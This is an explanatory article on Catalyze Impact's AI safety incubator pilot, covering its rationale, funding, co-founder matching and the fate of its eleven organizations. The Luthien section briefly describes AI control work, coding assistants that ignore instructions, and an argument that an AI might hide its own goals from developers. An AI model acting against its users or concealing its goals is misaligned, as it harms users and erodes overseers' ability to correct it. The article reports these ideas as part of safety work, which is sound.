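# Catalyze Impact's AI safety incubator pilot: design, results and lessons

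## Why Catalyze set out to create new AI safety organizations

Catalyze Impact is a non-profit that helps people found organizations working on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Its main activity is an incubator, a programme that gives prospective founders the co-founder, advice, contacts and early money they usually lack. Catalyze Impact ran the first full version, its pilot, from November 2024 to February 2025. The pilot began online and then moved to the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared workspace for AI safety groups. Catalyze Impact counts eleven new organizations from the pilot.

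Incubating organizations was not the original idea. Catalyze started out with a plan to help individual researchers work alone.

### From independent researchers to new organizations

In spring 2023 Alexandra Bos, a recent graduate, advertised for a co-founder for Catalyze Impact on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people looking for the most effective ways to do good. Bos estimated that only 100 to 300 people worldwide were doing AI safety research, and she attributed this to a shortage of jobs. Because research organizations were struggling to grow, she argued, the field would have to grow through independent researchers, who are self-employed and live on grants.

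As Bos described it, the trouble with independent research is that researchers also have to raise money, manage their own time, find their own colleagues and accept a serious career risk. Catalyze planned to take over as much of this as it could by helping with fundraising, building networks of peers and mentors, and coaching people to keep to a schedule. It also planned to offer fiscal sponsorship, in which an established non-profit receives a grant on behalf of someone who has no charity of their own, handles the administration and passes the money on. The researcher would become an "employee" on paper, with an institution's name on their CV, and Bos expected no restrictions on what they studied.

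One forum reader objected that half a dozen groups already did parts of this. Bos agreed that none of the services was new, but replied that the value lay in bundling them for people who had already trained, especially graduates of MATS (then called SERI MATS), a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. She hoped to start a pilot that July.

By autumn, Catalyze Impact had changed its plan. In November 2023 it announced on LessWrong, a public forum where much of the AI safety community debates, that it would incubate research organizations, and it named Charity Entrepreneurship as its model. Charity Entrepreneurship picks promising ideas for new charities, then recruits and pairs people to found them. Bos had applied to it and reached the last round of selection, roughly the top 3% of more than a thousand candidates.

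She had borrowed its research method too. In *Deciding what project/org to start*, Bos described how she decided to found Catalyze. She listed about 85 ideas, scored them against weighted criteria such as impact and personal fit, and asked four people to check her ratings. She then spent four to six hours on each of the ten best ideas and another 15 to 20 hours on each of the last three. Bos did not say whether this exercise produced the spring plan or the autumn one. But in a proposal posted in late 2023 on Manifund, a charitable funding website, Catalyze Impact said it chose incubation after comparing "dozens" of ways to build the field.

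In spring, Catalyze thought the way to address the shortage of research jobs was to make independent research easier. In its autumn proposal, it still saw much the same shortage, but now considered independent research a symptom of it. Working independently was a poor fallback for talented people, and not an option for a senior person with a mortgage and a family.

Charity Entrepreneurship did not intend to incubate AI safety organizations itself. In October 2023, a forum user started a thread titled *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?* (2023), asking why nobody was turning all the rejected talent into organizations. Joey replied for Charity Entrepreneurship that it had turned down money for this many times. He said none of its staff ranked AI as their top cause, mostly because they were sceptical about how much anyone could know in the area. To explain why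 other incubators had produced so little, he pointed to the post-mortem of an earlier attempt. A few weeks later, Kay Kozaronek replied in the same thread with a link to Catalyze.

Kozaronek was by then one of a core team of three. He had worked in business consulting, gone through MATS and co-founded a small research group, Cadenza Labs. Gábor Szórád had 15 years of experience in operations and management, with teams of five to 8,200 people, and had moved into AI safety full time only at the start of 2023. The foundation's board included Stan van Wingerden, who ran operations and finance at the research organization Timaeus, and Magdalena Wache, an independent safety researcher.

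### The bottleneck argument

Catalyze argued that training programmes produce more capable researchers than AI safety organizations hire. These organizations grow slowly because growth is difficult and not always good for them, and Catalyze saw no reason to expect this to change soon. Independent research suits few people, so most researchers who aren't hired move into other work, perhaps building more powerful AI. Experienced people from other fields don't enter AI safety because there are no posts to apply for. New organizations would create those posts, but most researchers have never started an organization and don't know a suitable cofounder, and an incubator can help with both problems.

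Marius Hobbhahn made the fullest public case for new organizations in September 2023, in *There should be more AI safety orgs*. He had just founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and was hiring. He wrote that one could probably start a handful of new organizations from Apollo's applicants alone. He guessed that 2 to 20 people met a reasonable bar for every available place, depending on whether one counted only those who could contribute within a month of being hired or also those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring.

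Hobbhahn also argued that the field needed to grow quickly. If making AI safe is about as hard as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, which employed 130,000 and 400,000 people, the field has to grow roughly a thousandfold. A few existing organizations might manage tenfold growth every four years, but Hobbhahn expected transformative AI early enough that he wanted tenfold growth every two years, which he thought would require new organizations. He thought little would be lost if a new organization failed, since many of the people involved would otherwise not be working on safety, and its staff could move to another group.

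The ratio is an employer's impression. Hobbhahn acknowledged that he had no solid method behind it and called the piece biased. He also drew on rejections from several organizations and training programmes, and the rejected applicants probably overlap because the same person often applies to all of them.

A harder problem is that senior people may be scarce. Under a later forum post, *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator instead*, one commenter had heard that technical safety research was short of research managers. If so, a new organization would compete with existing ones for the same few people. Hobbhahn had already answered a version of this objection, arguing that people learn to lead research by leading it, and that many potential mentors work at large companies where they mentor hardly anyone. The disagreement is about whether new organizations develop research leaders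 or only move them from existing ones, and neither side had data on this.

Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, later reported in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications to MATS from would-be researchers were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of researchers working in the field grew only 1.25-fold. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. These figures are consistent with the bottleneck explanation, but they could also reflect the programme becoming better known, and applications are a poor measure of ability. One commenter told Kidd that median participant quality had fallen over the last few cohorts; Kidd answered that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen. The commenter also disputed the inference, arguing that anyone who only wanted a bigger field could join a large existing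 organization, which would readily absorb the talent, and that the field lacked founders with a good grasp of the problem.

By 2026 there was a second argument for creating new organizations. That year EA Funds, a grantmaker within effective altruism, closed its Long-Term Future Fund and announced a Transformative AI Fund to replace it. "What's scarce is organizations", EA Funds wrote in the announcement. Catalyze and Hobbhahn had based their case in 2023 on a surplus of people, while EA Funds bases its case mainly on a coming surplus of money. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. Only organizations that can hire staff and run projects can absorb sums like that. EA Funds sees plenty of courses and fellowships that develop people, but much less support for starting organizations.

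EA Funds argues that the number of people who try to found an organization depends on how hard it is to try, though it does not claim that founders are plentiful. Months of uncertain fundraising put off people who could take a secure job instead. Whether someone tries often depends on a first grant of $25,000, and many large funders do not make grants that small. EA Funds was raising money for such grants, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Even so, three years on, a funder was describing much the same gap that Catalyze had set out to fill.

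### Would helping to create organizations do good?

The most searching reply to the November 2023 announcement came from a LessWrong commenter whom Catalyze addressed as Joe. He was very probably Joe Collman, who regularly writes about AI safety strategy there and whose other comments share the unusual habit of putting whole phrases in square brackets. Joe agreed that a great world would contain many more AI safety organizations. But he pointed out that this doesn't mean starting many new ones always makes the world better, and even less that a programme designed to start them would. Because Catalyze was proposing such a programme, it had to defend that last claim.

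Joe worried about which organizations an incubator would favour. Impact varies enormously and can be negative, so what new organizations work on matters more than how many there are. The most valuable ones are likely to be among the hardest to create, because their ideas are neglected and hard to explain to a funder. If an incubator makes founding a little easier for everyone, people will still start with the easiest projects, which are close to existing work and have a plan that reads well after a few months. Joe wanted Catalyze to focus on people whose ideas were hard to explain. He also thought that a group meant to spend six months exploring needed about two years of guaranteed money, since otherwise a risky choice could end the organization. He disagreed with Hobbhahn's suggestion that new groups without a research agenda could spend a year replicating or extending other people's work,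 and asked when they would have time to understand the problem more deeply.

Joe still thought the programme was a good idea. Catalyze Impact thanked him, called some of his points valid and promised to consider them, but barely answered them. The Manifund proposal partly answers them, since a panel of experts with differing opinions would judge the research directions. But two of the three criteria were a clear path to impact and the ability to scale, and participants would pitch to funders at the end of a three-month programme, so they would face pressures much like those Joe had described.

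Another commenter asked what would stop Catalyze from repeating history, since all the leading AI companies seemed to have begun as attempts to found safety organizations. A third reader disputed this history, saying that Anthropic meant to build large models from the outset and that DeepMind was hardly a safety organization, though people worried about safety had supported both. Catalyze listed several safeguards against the risk. It would select participants for their commitment to reducing the worst risks from AI, and help founders choose a legal structure, write a charter that made a change of mission harder, and vet investors and board members. One reader suggested keeping an option to buy each organization for a billion dollars, so that nobody would have much reason to make it worth more.

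In its proposal, Catalyze Impact rated the danger of speeding up AI development as unlikely. Hobbhahn's 2023 judgement that an organization with less than about $50 million could not train models near the frontier gives this some support. But a small group can also speed up AI development by publishing a useful technique or selling a tool, and the main protection against that was Catalyze's judgement of the founders.

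### An earlier attempt, and a cautious funder

The post-mortem Charity Entrepreneurship had pointed to was about the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran from April 2020 to May 2021. The project tried to help people start organizations that would benefit the long-term future in several areas, including AI risk. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded the project, which spent about $300,000.

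Finding willing people was easy, with more than 250 answering a survey, but fewer than 25 of them had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work. A ten-week, part-time fellowship for ten people cost about $80,000 and took staff and advisers about 1,300 hours. It produced seven founding groups, of which five applied for seed funding and three received offers. When the retrospective appeared, only one person was taking the money and pursuing the project. In a separate trial, the team tried to match 15 existing ideas with founders, but only one idea reached the stage where its backer assessed candidates. Leung also advised three young organizations, who rated the sessions very useful, but she stopped because she thought the advice had mostly brought forward conversations that would have happened anyway.

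The three founders concluded that some project of this kind should exist, that it should be specialized, and that very few people were qualified to run it. They doubted that they had been qualified themselves. They thought an incubator team needed experience of starting and advising organizations as well as knowledge of the field, and they would be sceptical of any team without experience in the area where it planned to launch projects. A commenter posting as An1lam thought this far too strict, arguing that nobody would need an incubator if experienced longtermist founders were common, and that the people behind several successful effective altruist organizations had not founded an organization before. Leung accepted much of this and explained that the people in short supply were those who could launch something substantial straight away.

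By that standard, Catalyze had chosen a sensible scope but had a team short on experience. Kidd thought so too when he gave it $15,000 in late 2023 through Manifund, where he had a budget to give out. The MATS researchers he knew often wanted to found organizations but had no business experience and few possible co-founders among their friends, and he saw nobody else preparing to build an incubator for them. His reservations were that Bos and Kozaronek had little experience founding or growing organizations, that nobody on the core team had significant experience in AI safety grantmaking, and that some projects might advance AI capabilities more than safety. He advised recruiting people with expertise in grantmaking and in research that could advance both safety and capabilities.

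Kidd also worried that there might not be enough high-level research talent to produce many viable organizations right away. This is compatible with the bottleneck argument, because a field can have a surplus of employable researchers but too few people able to lead them, and an incubator depends on the leaders. He therefore recommended a small trial before anyone paid for a large programme, to see how good the founders and projects were and whether funders and venture investors wanted them.

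He was open about his considerable conflicts of interest. He advised Catalyze without pay. Kozaronek was a MATS alumnus, and many future participants probably would be too, so funders might credit their success to MATS. He had also co-founded LISA, where Catalyze hoped to hold the programme, and sat on its board. His grant shows that someone who knew the talent pool well believed in the idea, though he was not an outsider.

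The money covered about three months of Catalyze's work. Catalyze was already planning small trials and had started running some of them. By June 2024 it had held a one-week design sprint with a new organization that tests AI models, advised several other founders and collected about 130 expressions of interest. It had also raised roughly $130,000, enough for a reduced version of the programme. The expressions of interest showed that people wanted to take part, but Catalyze would learn only from the pilot whether they would make good founders and whether anyone would fund them.

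## How the pilot selected, matched and supported founders

The pilot started later than Catalyze Impact had intended and spent less time in London. In its 2023 proposal, Catalyze Impact planned to bring up to 20 people together in early 2024, for one month online and two in person. When it invited applications in August 2024, it scheduled the online Phase 1 for November and December and Phase 2 in London for January.

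### The budget and the delays

Catalyze Impact budgeted $635,000 for the original version, or nearly $32,000 per participant. This included $149,000 for two months' accommodation in London, $146,000 for stipends of about $2,400 a month, and $139,000 for eight months' salaries for four full-time staff. The rest was for office and venue space ($41,000), travel and administration ($44,000), lunches ($18,000), guest lecturers ($15,000) and a 15% reserve ($83,000).

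Catalyze was willing to run a reduced version if it raised at least $260,000, and it predicted the drawbacks of each saving. Moving more of the programme online would make it harder to judge whether two people could work together, and participants would meet fewer people in London's AI safety community. Shortening the programme from three months to two would leave participants little time to prepare for their first fundraising round, which might put off senior people who needed more financial certainty. If participants had to find and pay for their own housing, some would be unable to come because the stipend was already low.

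Catalyze also considered taking 16 people instead of 20, but feared that fewer would find a co-founder and that far fewer successful organizations would result. Each participant would have had 15 others to choose from instead of 19. Because a good partner needs complementary skills and an interest in the same project, most people would have only a few real candidates, and losing one or two could matter.

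By mid-2024 Catalyze Impact had raised roughly $130,000, half its stated minimum, but it now thought this would pay for an "adjusted version". The August announcement shows that some of the savings came from a shorter stay in London and from letting participants request a stipend instead of budgeting one for everybody, as the proposal had. Catalyze did not state the stipend amount or the number of places.

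The pilot's final cost does not appear in Catalyze's updates or on its funders' pages, and it can't be worked out by adding up the known grants, because they may overlap. The grant programme Lightspeed gave Catalyze $30,000 in August 2023. Donors on Manifund, mainly Ryan Kidd of MATS, gave about $16,000, which Catalyze spent mostly on salaries while it looked for money for the pilot. The $130,000 may include both sums.

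Catalyze was also applying to larger funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues do not name Catalyze among the recipients from May 2023 to April 2024 in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*. This doesn't rule out a grant, since 13 grantees asked the fund not to report on them and others appear anonymously. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $74,000 for Catalyze from the donor Jaan Tallinn, including $40,000 that the fund awarded before its evaluators had finished. Only one of the three groups of evaluators recommended any money for Catalyze, though the fund deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. The announcement came after the pilot, so the grant is little evidence of how Catalyze paid for it.

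The start date slipped several times. Under the proposal, the programme would begin in the first quarter of 2024, but Catalyze Impact's call for interested founders gave the second quarter. In its mid-2024 update, Catalyze expected to open applications in June, once it had finished hiring, and to start the programme around August. It later extended the application deadline to 8 September, and the online part began in November. Fundraising and hiring probably caused most of the delay.

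Catalyze Impact used the wait to run small trials, much as Kidd had advised. It had planned two kinds, one to coach very young organizations and one to help people find a co-founder. At the time it could operate on about $5,000 a month, so the first $15,000 to $20,000 would cover its running costs and online trials that cost almost nothing. With up to $60,000, it hoped to bring a few founders together in person for a small version of the programme.

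Besides the design sprint, Catalyze held consultations in which it worked through founders' main difficulties and introduced some founders to possible co-founders and funders. About 25 people attended a dinner on AI safety entrepreneurship around the time of an effective altruism conference in London, and about 40 attended a question-and-answer session with three founders. Another event, in the San Francisco Bay Area, brought together many of the main organizations that test AI models.

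These trials gave Catalyze much more practice in advising founders and finding candidates than in matching strangers through joint work, which was the central part of the pilot. Catalyze's mid-2024 update does not list the miniature programme among its activities.

### Who Catalyze was looking for

The August announcement was for people who wanted to found technical AI safety research organizations. Catalyze Impact wanted committed, persistent people who could work without much direction and who saw preventing the worst outcomes from AI as a priority. It also asked for a "scout mindset", a readiness to look for new evidence and change course in response. Applicants needed either a preliminary plan for an organization or a willingness to join someone who had such a plan.

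Ideally they also fitted one of three profiles:

- Technical people had experience in research or engineering and a good understanding of AI safety, for example from a job in the field, from MATS or from several AI research projects.
- Operational or entrepreneurial generalists knew about things like finance, law, hiring and contracts, or had founded an organization before. They needed only as much knowledge of AI safety as an introductory course from the training organization BlueDot would give them.
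- All-rounders had some of both skill sets and at least a reasonable understanding of AI safety.

Catalyze based its founder profiles on the aim that each team have both technical knowledge and entrepreneurial skill. A researcher with an agenda but no business skills could meet someone who knew how to run an organization but lacked a research agenda.

Catalyze Impact's 2023 proposal set stricter written requirements. Generalists needed about two years of project management experience. Researchers needed a good academic or engineering record, an aptitude for managing research and a proposal that an external board found promising. Everyone had to be "easy to work with", because Catalyze thought a poor fit between co-founders was one of the likelier reasons for a new organization to have little impact. It hoped to attract at least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs.

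The 2024 announcement lists no minimum years of experience and no external board, and Catalyze Impact encouraged people who were unsure whether they qualified to apply. This made applying easier, but with more than 200 applicants, Catalyze could still be selective. Founders could come from anywhere in the world and could choose between a non-profit and a company.

### Testing a partnership by working together

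Participants spent Phase 1 mainly on joint projects. Two people who get on well in conversation may still disagree about how to divide the work, how fast to go or whether a research idea is any good. They are more likely to discover this by producing something together, and a failed project harms them far less than a split after they have registered an organization and hired staff. Catalyze Impact also wanted participants to use the projects to develop their proposals, so that even a pair who separated might leave with better ones.

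Charity Entrepreneurship, on which Catalyze modelled itself, uses a similar method. For the first five weeks, its participants work in pairs on two projects a day. They begin by getting to know everyone, and each week they submit their preferred ideas and partners, which influences the next week's projects. By the end of the five weeks, each participant has a few favourite combinations of idea and co-founder, and the staff recommend teams based on these preferences and the likely impact.

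Towards the end of Phase 1, participants decided whether to commit to Phase 2 in London with the co-founder they had found. Catalyze also assessed whether each pair was a good fit for Phase 2, so a pair that wanted to continue could still be turned down.

The original plan had left this decision until later. Under the 2023 proposal, participants would spend the first month on lectures and workshops about subjects such as fundraising, research management and hiring, with assignments that let them try working together. They would finish forming teams in London. Catalyze Impact's call for interested founders described testing co-founder fit as a focus of the in-person part.

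Under the 2024 timetable, participants had to choose a partner before they had worked together in person. This probably saved money, since Catalyze needed to support only the more promising pairs in London. But it moved the most important decision into the online part, where Catalyze had expected fit to be harder to judge. Pairs were supposed to keep testing their partnership in London, so a badly matched pair could still split up then, though they would have few alternatives by that point.

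Catalyze set itself the demanding target that at least three in five participants would find a co-founder and still be working with them four months after the programme.

BlueDot aimed much lower when it ran a five-day incubator for seven people at its office in 2025, and still had trouble. On the first day it set a goal of finding at least one pair of co-founders ready to build something, but the organizers realized that same day that none of the seven would start anything together. BlueDot concluded that "Co-founder matching is really hard". It thought the participants were capable, but it had not selected them for fit as co-founders. They had signed up for a course, which BlueDot turned into an incubator on the first day. The group also mixed technical people, policy people and generalists, which gave the discussions variety but made it harder to get far with any one kind of project.

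The week produced six documents setting out a problem and a possible solution, on subjects from data centre security to crisis simulations. One participant went from a first thought on Tuesday to a compelling pitch on Friday. So people could develop an idea quickly even though they had not found a cofounder. For the next round, BlueDot planned to screen applicants with interviews and writing samples, choose a single track (policy, research or business), and attract more people who already had a partner, such as a friend or classmate.

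Five days with seven people is a weak test of matching, and Catalyze avoided BlueDot's most obvious mistakes. Catalyze's participants knew from the start that they were looking for a co-founder, had weeks to find one, and had applied to a programme for one kind of organization. Two of BlueDot's conclusions are harder to dismiss. It wanted more ready-made pairs, which suggests it doubted how many it could create itself. It was also convinced that working in the same room makes a real difference, and Catalyze's participants had to choose their partners online.

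### Mentors and money in London

In London, the founders worked on their own organizations, prepared to raise money and used Catalyze's help when they wanted it. Catalyze Impact provided the stipend, office hours with mentors and advisers, and chances to meet people in the field. Francesca Gomez, who co-founded one of the pilot's organizations, later described weekly sessions in which the staff, mentors and safety experts gave candid feedback. Catalyze Impact selected and published her account, so it is better evidence of the kind of support founders received than of how well that support usually worked.

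Catalyze wanted the London location to help founders get to know the safety organizations there, including Apollo Research, MATS and the UK government's AI taskforce. In its proposal, it hoped that participants would meet an average of at least 20 people whom they would be comfortable asking for a favour.

The founders could also pitch for funding. Catalyze had rated a lack of later funding as another of the likelier reasons an organization would have little impact, so it set up two networks. These are the Seed Funding Circle, for donors to non-profit teams, and the Investor Network, for venture capitalists and angel investors (individuals who put their own money into young companies).

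Catalyze Impact asks members of the circle to be able to donate at least $15,000 a year, and members of the Investor Network to be able to invest at least $20,000. There is no minimum per round. Catalyze expected about two rounds a year, each taking a member two to ten hours. In each round, the circle's donors consider three to six proposals, mostly from teams that have gone through the incubator. They can decide for themselves or defer to independent regrantors, who are AI safety experts who choose grants for others. This lets donors who cannot judge a research agenda take part, but a few regrantors could end up deciding where much of the money goes.

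Catalyze thought that about $50,000 to $300,000 from the network could be enough to launch an organization. It would take four donors who could give only the minimum to fund a $50,000 grant, and twenty to fund one of $300,000, and they would have little or nothing left for any other team that year. The network therefore needs either many members or a few much richer ones.

The size of the grant also affects what a team can attempt. Joe, the LessWrong commenter, had wanted about two years of guaranteed money for groups exploring risky ideas. With no other expenses, $300,000 would pay two founders $75,000 a year each for two years, but $50,000 would pay them only $12,500 a year each. Catalyze asked donors to take risks in the hope of a few large successes, but a team with a grant near the bottom of the range would soon have to raise more money and would need results from its first few months.

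For-profit teams could seek money through the Investor Network. Most eligible start-ups had never received investment. Catalyze wanted investors who cared about AI safety, but it also appealed to their commercial interest by citing a forecast that the market for technology to use and govern AI safely would reach $276 billion by 2030. A company could raise money from them for work that customers would pay for, while research with no obvious customer would have to rely on the circle.

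Catalyze scheduled a proposal round for non-profits and a pitch event for companies in early February 2025, at the end of the pilot. It was still recruiting donors and investors during the programme, and advised those who wanted to join the preparations to come forward by 10 January. Founders therefore had to commit to a partner and go to London before they could know how much funding would be available.

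## The eleven organizations and what became of them

When Catalyze Impact introduced the eleven organizations in March 2025, it reported that its funding network had already helped some of them get a first grant or investment. All eleven were still seeking funding. The table gives their aims, legal forms and funding requests as the founders described them that month.

| Organization | Aim | Founders | Legal form | Money sought | Latest known status |
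|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Work out how AI agents could cause serious harm, and test safeguards against it | Francesca Gomez, Sebastien Ben M'Barek | Probably non-profit | $400,000 | Finished its first research project in 2025 and planned more |
| Unnamed, in stealth | Build AI tools that speed up safety research | Jacques Thibodeau | Public benefit corporation | $400,000 | Merged into Coordinal Research |
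| TamperSec | Make a secure box that detects tampering with AI hardware | Jonathan Happel | Company | $1.5 million, plus $500,000 for a transparency project | March 2025: hiring engineers; later status not checked |
| Netholabs | Record the brains and behaviour of mice, as a step towards simulating whole brains | Catalin Mitelut, Christian Larsen, Jamie Boyd | Company | Investment, no sum given | March 2025: preparing a funding round; later status not checked |
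| More Light | Protect people inside AI companies who speak up, and support legal action | Jay Ready | Non-profit | About $700,000 | March 2025: building a network of legal and security experts; later status not checked |
| Lyra Research | Automate safety research with AI agents | Ronak Mehta | Probably non-profit | $100,000 | Became Coordinal Research, which wound down in 2026 |
| Luthien | Turn research on controlling AI systems into usable software | Jai Dhyani | Non-profit | $500,000 | Dhyani left the software to a separate company in mid-2026 |
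| Live Theory | Develop research methods and tools that AI adapts to each context | Sahil | Non-profit, open to becoming a company | $100,000 to $500,000 | March 2025: experimenting with interfaces; later status not checked |
| Anchor Research | Test whether AI agents still behave safely after running for days or weeks | Diogo Cruz | Probably non-profit | $50,000 to $200,000 | March 2025: had a first testing framework; later status not checked |
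| Aintelope | Study whether mechanisms behind human and animal cooperation can make AI safer | Angie Normandale, Joel Pyykkö | Non-profit | 475,000, currency not given | March 2025: planning simulations and two or three papers; later status not checked |
| AI Leadership Collective | Run a fellowship for AI company staff who want to improve safety practices | Rupi Sureshkumar, Cecilia Callas | Non-profit | $264,000 for six months | Callas later worked on AI safety communications; status of the fellowship not checked |

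### Who had a co-founder, and who had already started

Nine of the sixteen founders on the list shared an organization with somebody else. The other seven were on their own, although the main purpose of Phase 1 had been to find a partner. Mehta was alone because he and his first partner, another participant, had split towards the end of January. He then began working with Thibodeau. Catalyze still listed their organizations, Lyra and the stealth organization, separately in March, but the two founders were already working together, which would reduce the eleven organizations to ten.

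Nine founders out of sixteen is just short of Catalyze's three-in-five target for lasting partnerships. Including Mehta and Thibodeau would make it eleven, which would exceed the target. But the count excludes participants who dropped out before the list was drawn up, and some of the partners may have known each other before they applied. Mehta and Thibodeau's partnership also shows how easy the target is to meet, since it outlasted the four months Catalyze had set but ended in October 2025, about eight months after the programme.

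At least one of the organizations, TamperSec, was older than the pilot. It had been working full time since September 2024, before Phase 1 began, and had built two versions of its hardware by March. The hardware is a box that fits onto existing servers and erases a secret key if someone interferes with the equipment, which could help governments check that others are keeping to an agreement on AI. Besides Catalyze, TamperSec's backers included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the talent programme Impact Academy and a programme run by the start-up investor Entrepreneur First.

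Netholabs very probably existed before the pilot too. It was planning its third animal research facility in March, and three founders who met in November could hardly have set up the first two in four months. Live Theory had the equivalent of about four full-time people working on its projects, and Aintelope had a legal entity in Germany and a team spread over several countries. Both look more like existing projects that joined an incubator, though either could have grown that quickly. Luthien, Wiser Human and Lyra are the clearest cases of organizations that began in the pilot.

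Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open* called for technical research organizations, but the cohort also included other kinds. More Light offered legal, security and professional support to insiders, and said it was already protecting someone in a dispute with a leading AI company. AI Leadership Collective planned a three-day retreat and three months of mentoring for 25 employees of such companies. Both might reduce risk, but neither was a technical research organization. Catalyze did not explain the change. It may have widened its criteria for promising founders, or some participants may have changed their plans.

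Few of the organizations settled in London. Three gave it as their only base, and More Light was split between London and San Francisco. Most of the others were on the west coast of the United States or, like TamperSec, expected to move there. Their founders could keep the contacts they had made during the programme, but would not meet them by chance at work.

Ten of the eleven organizations specified how much funding they sought, and their minimum requests totaled roughly $4.5 million. In its final report on Manifund, Catalyze Impact credited its Seed Funding Circle with about $315,000 for three organizations: nearly $190,000 for Luthien, $110,000 for Coordinal and $15,000 for Wiser Human. Catalyze presented these three as highlights, so others may have raised money too. The founders of all three have written about what happened next, in two cases at length.

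### Luthien

Jai Dhyani was a machine-learning engineer at Meta and Amazon before he went through MATS. In a testimonial that Catalyze published, he said he started the incubator with no idea how to build a company or a non-profit, and that it gave him "the structure, information, and connections" he needed. Within three months of the incubator ending, he had enough money for more than a year.

Most of that money came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a grantmaker. *Luthien*, an early version of Dhyani's fundraising page, put the total at about $187,000, which is very probably the sum that Catalyze rounded to $190,000. The fund had given $150,000 of it, and individuals had given the rest in amounts of about $5,000 to $20,000. Either the fund belonged to Catalyze's circle or Catalyze was counting a grant that came through a contact in the circle. Without that grant, the circle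 would have contributed about $37,000 to Luthien. Ryan Kidd of MATS was also among Luthien's donors.

Luthien worked on AI control, which means preventing a model from causing harm even if it acts against its users' wishes, for instance by monitoring what it does. Most of this work was happening in laboratories. Dhyani wanted to try it on everyday problems, such as coding assistants that ignore instructions, to learn things that would help AI companies when they had to control far more capable systems. He built Luthien Proxy, a free program that sits between an application and its AI model and can check or change what passes between them.

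He also gained a co-founder, Scott Wofford, apparently from outside the pilot. Wofford appears on the *Luthien* page of UW CoMotion at the University of Washington but not in Catalyze's March list.

In early 2026 Luthien announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. It had joined an accelerator, Seldon Lab, that accepted only for-profit organizations. It also found grants too slow for a market in which coding agents were spreading quickly, and it was still waiting for the US tax authorities to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible. The new company's charter provided for an outside body to elect a director who would protect the mission, but the founders put off filling the seat. Catalyze had promised in 2023 to help founders write protections of this kind. Until the seat was filled, the mission depended on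 the two founders, who had signed pledges and held shares with seven times the normal votes.

Dhyani left the project a few months later and explained why in *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use*. The proxy's main advantage was supposed to be that it worked with any application. But coding was converging on a few tools, especially Anthropic's Claude Code, and their makers were adding their own protections, which could use information unavailable to the proxy. The leading AI companies were also developing their own monitoring. Then model providers, particularly Anthropic, began to restrict the use of ordinary subscriptions through outside software, so Dhyani could no longer promise that the proxy's users would keep their accounts.

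He took this fairly cheerfully. Companies were gaining experience with control methods, which is what he had wanted, and he counted that among the best reasons for a project to fail. This is reasonable, but it also means that most of what Luthien hoped to bring about was happening without it. Dhyani had also developed doubts about AI control. He argued that if developers block every sign that an AI has goals of its own, they give it a reason to hide those goals.

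Luthien Proxy cost donors about $164,000, of which 87% went on pay. The company still maintains it under Wofford. Dhyani, a founder from the pilot, now uses the original non-profit for a new research project. Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs* proposes to study how people and AI systems can come to trust each other, partly by finding ways to test models without deceiving them. Separatrix began with about $30,000 left over from Luthien, and Dhyani has since received about $205,000 in donations for it through Manifund.

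### Coordinal Research

Ronak Mehta had finished MATS and quit his job as a machine-learning engineer when he applied to Catalyze. In a post-mortem for Coordinal Research, he recalled scoring possible projects against weighted criteria as part of his application. This pointed him towards automating safety research, which he had not really considered before and which Thibodeau was already working on. Their fundraising page for Coordinal Research described a merger of Lyra and Vectis AI, the latter apparently being the stealth organization's name.

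Mehta and Thibodeau wanted a researcher to be able to describe an experiment, such as a variation on a published result, and get back a report after AI agents had written and run the code. Companies were already automating research that made AI more capable, and the two thought safety research would fall behind unless someone automated it too.

Mehta gives the Seed Funding Circle less credit for the money than Catalyze does. The funder had heard him and Thibodeau pitch at Catalyze and turned them down. A contact from a shared workspace reintroduced them in April 2025, Mehta spent about three hours on one email, and the two founders closed an investment of $125,000, with some support from others. This is probably roughly the same money as the $110,000 that Catalyze reports. The programme introduced the founders to their eventual funder, but they needed a second introduction and a better pitch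 to get the investment.

None of Coordinal Research's grant applications succeeded, and its legal form caused trouble. Thibodeau reported for Coordinal that the Long-Term Future Fund had rejected it because it had applied as a for-profit. Coordinal had told the fund two weeks earlier that it was becoming a non-profit, but too late for that round. Catalyze's report also calls Coordinal a non-profit, but by then or soon afterwards it was a company again. Mehta, tired of the indecision and frustrated with slow grants, had registered a company in Delaware in a day.

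Mehta calculated that more than half of the $125,000 would go on computing and contractors, and that the rest could not pay two salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area for more than six months. That autumn he and Thibodeau joined another accelerator, where they and the other AI safety teams found that investors mostly wanted security products. Mehta and Thibodeau parted in October. Mehta started again with a new partner in November, but that partnership ended in late January 2026.

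Mehta then made a last attempt to prove that the idea worked. He ran his system on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that Dhyani had helped to create, and in a month, with about $30,000 of computing, raised the system's average score from 0.547 to 1.624. But when he showed the product to a friend in February, the friend could not work out how to use it. In April the foundation Coefficient Giving declined to fund his $1 million budget for the next year, citing too little research experience. Mehta had already mentally moved on by then, and he suspended the organization's operations.

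The AI companies had overtaken him, as they had Dhyani. Claude Code made one of his early tools redundant, and its later features replaced another. He concluded that outsiders will usually lose if they build tools that the companies have their own reasons to build. He also blamed himself for doing three jobs at once and for showing people almost nothing until it was too late. He thought he should have worked on the benchmark six to ten months earlier, because funders could see its results.

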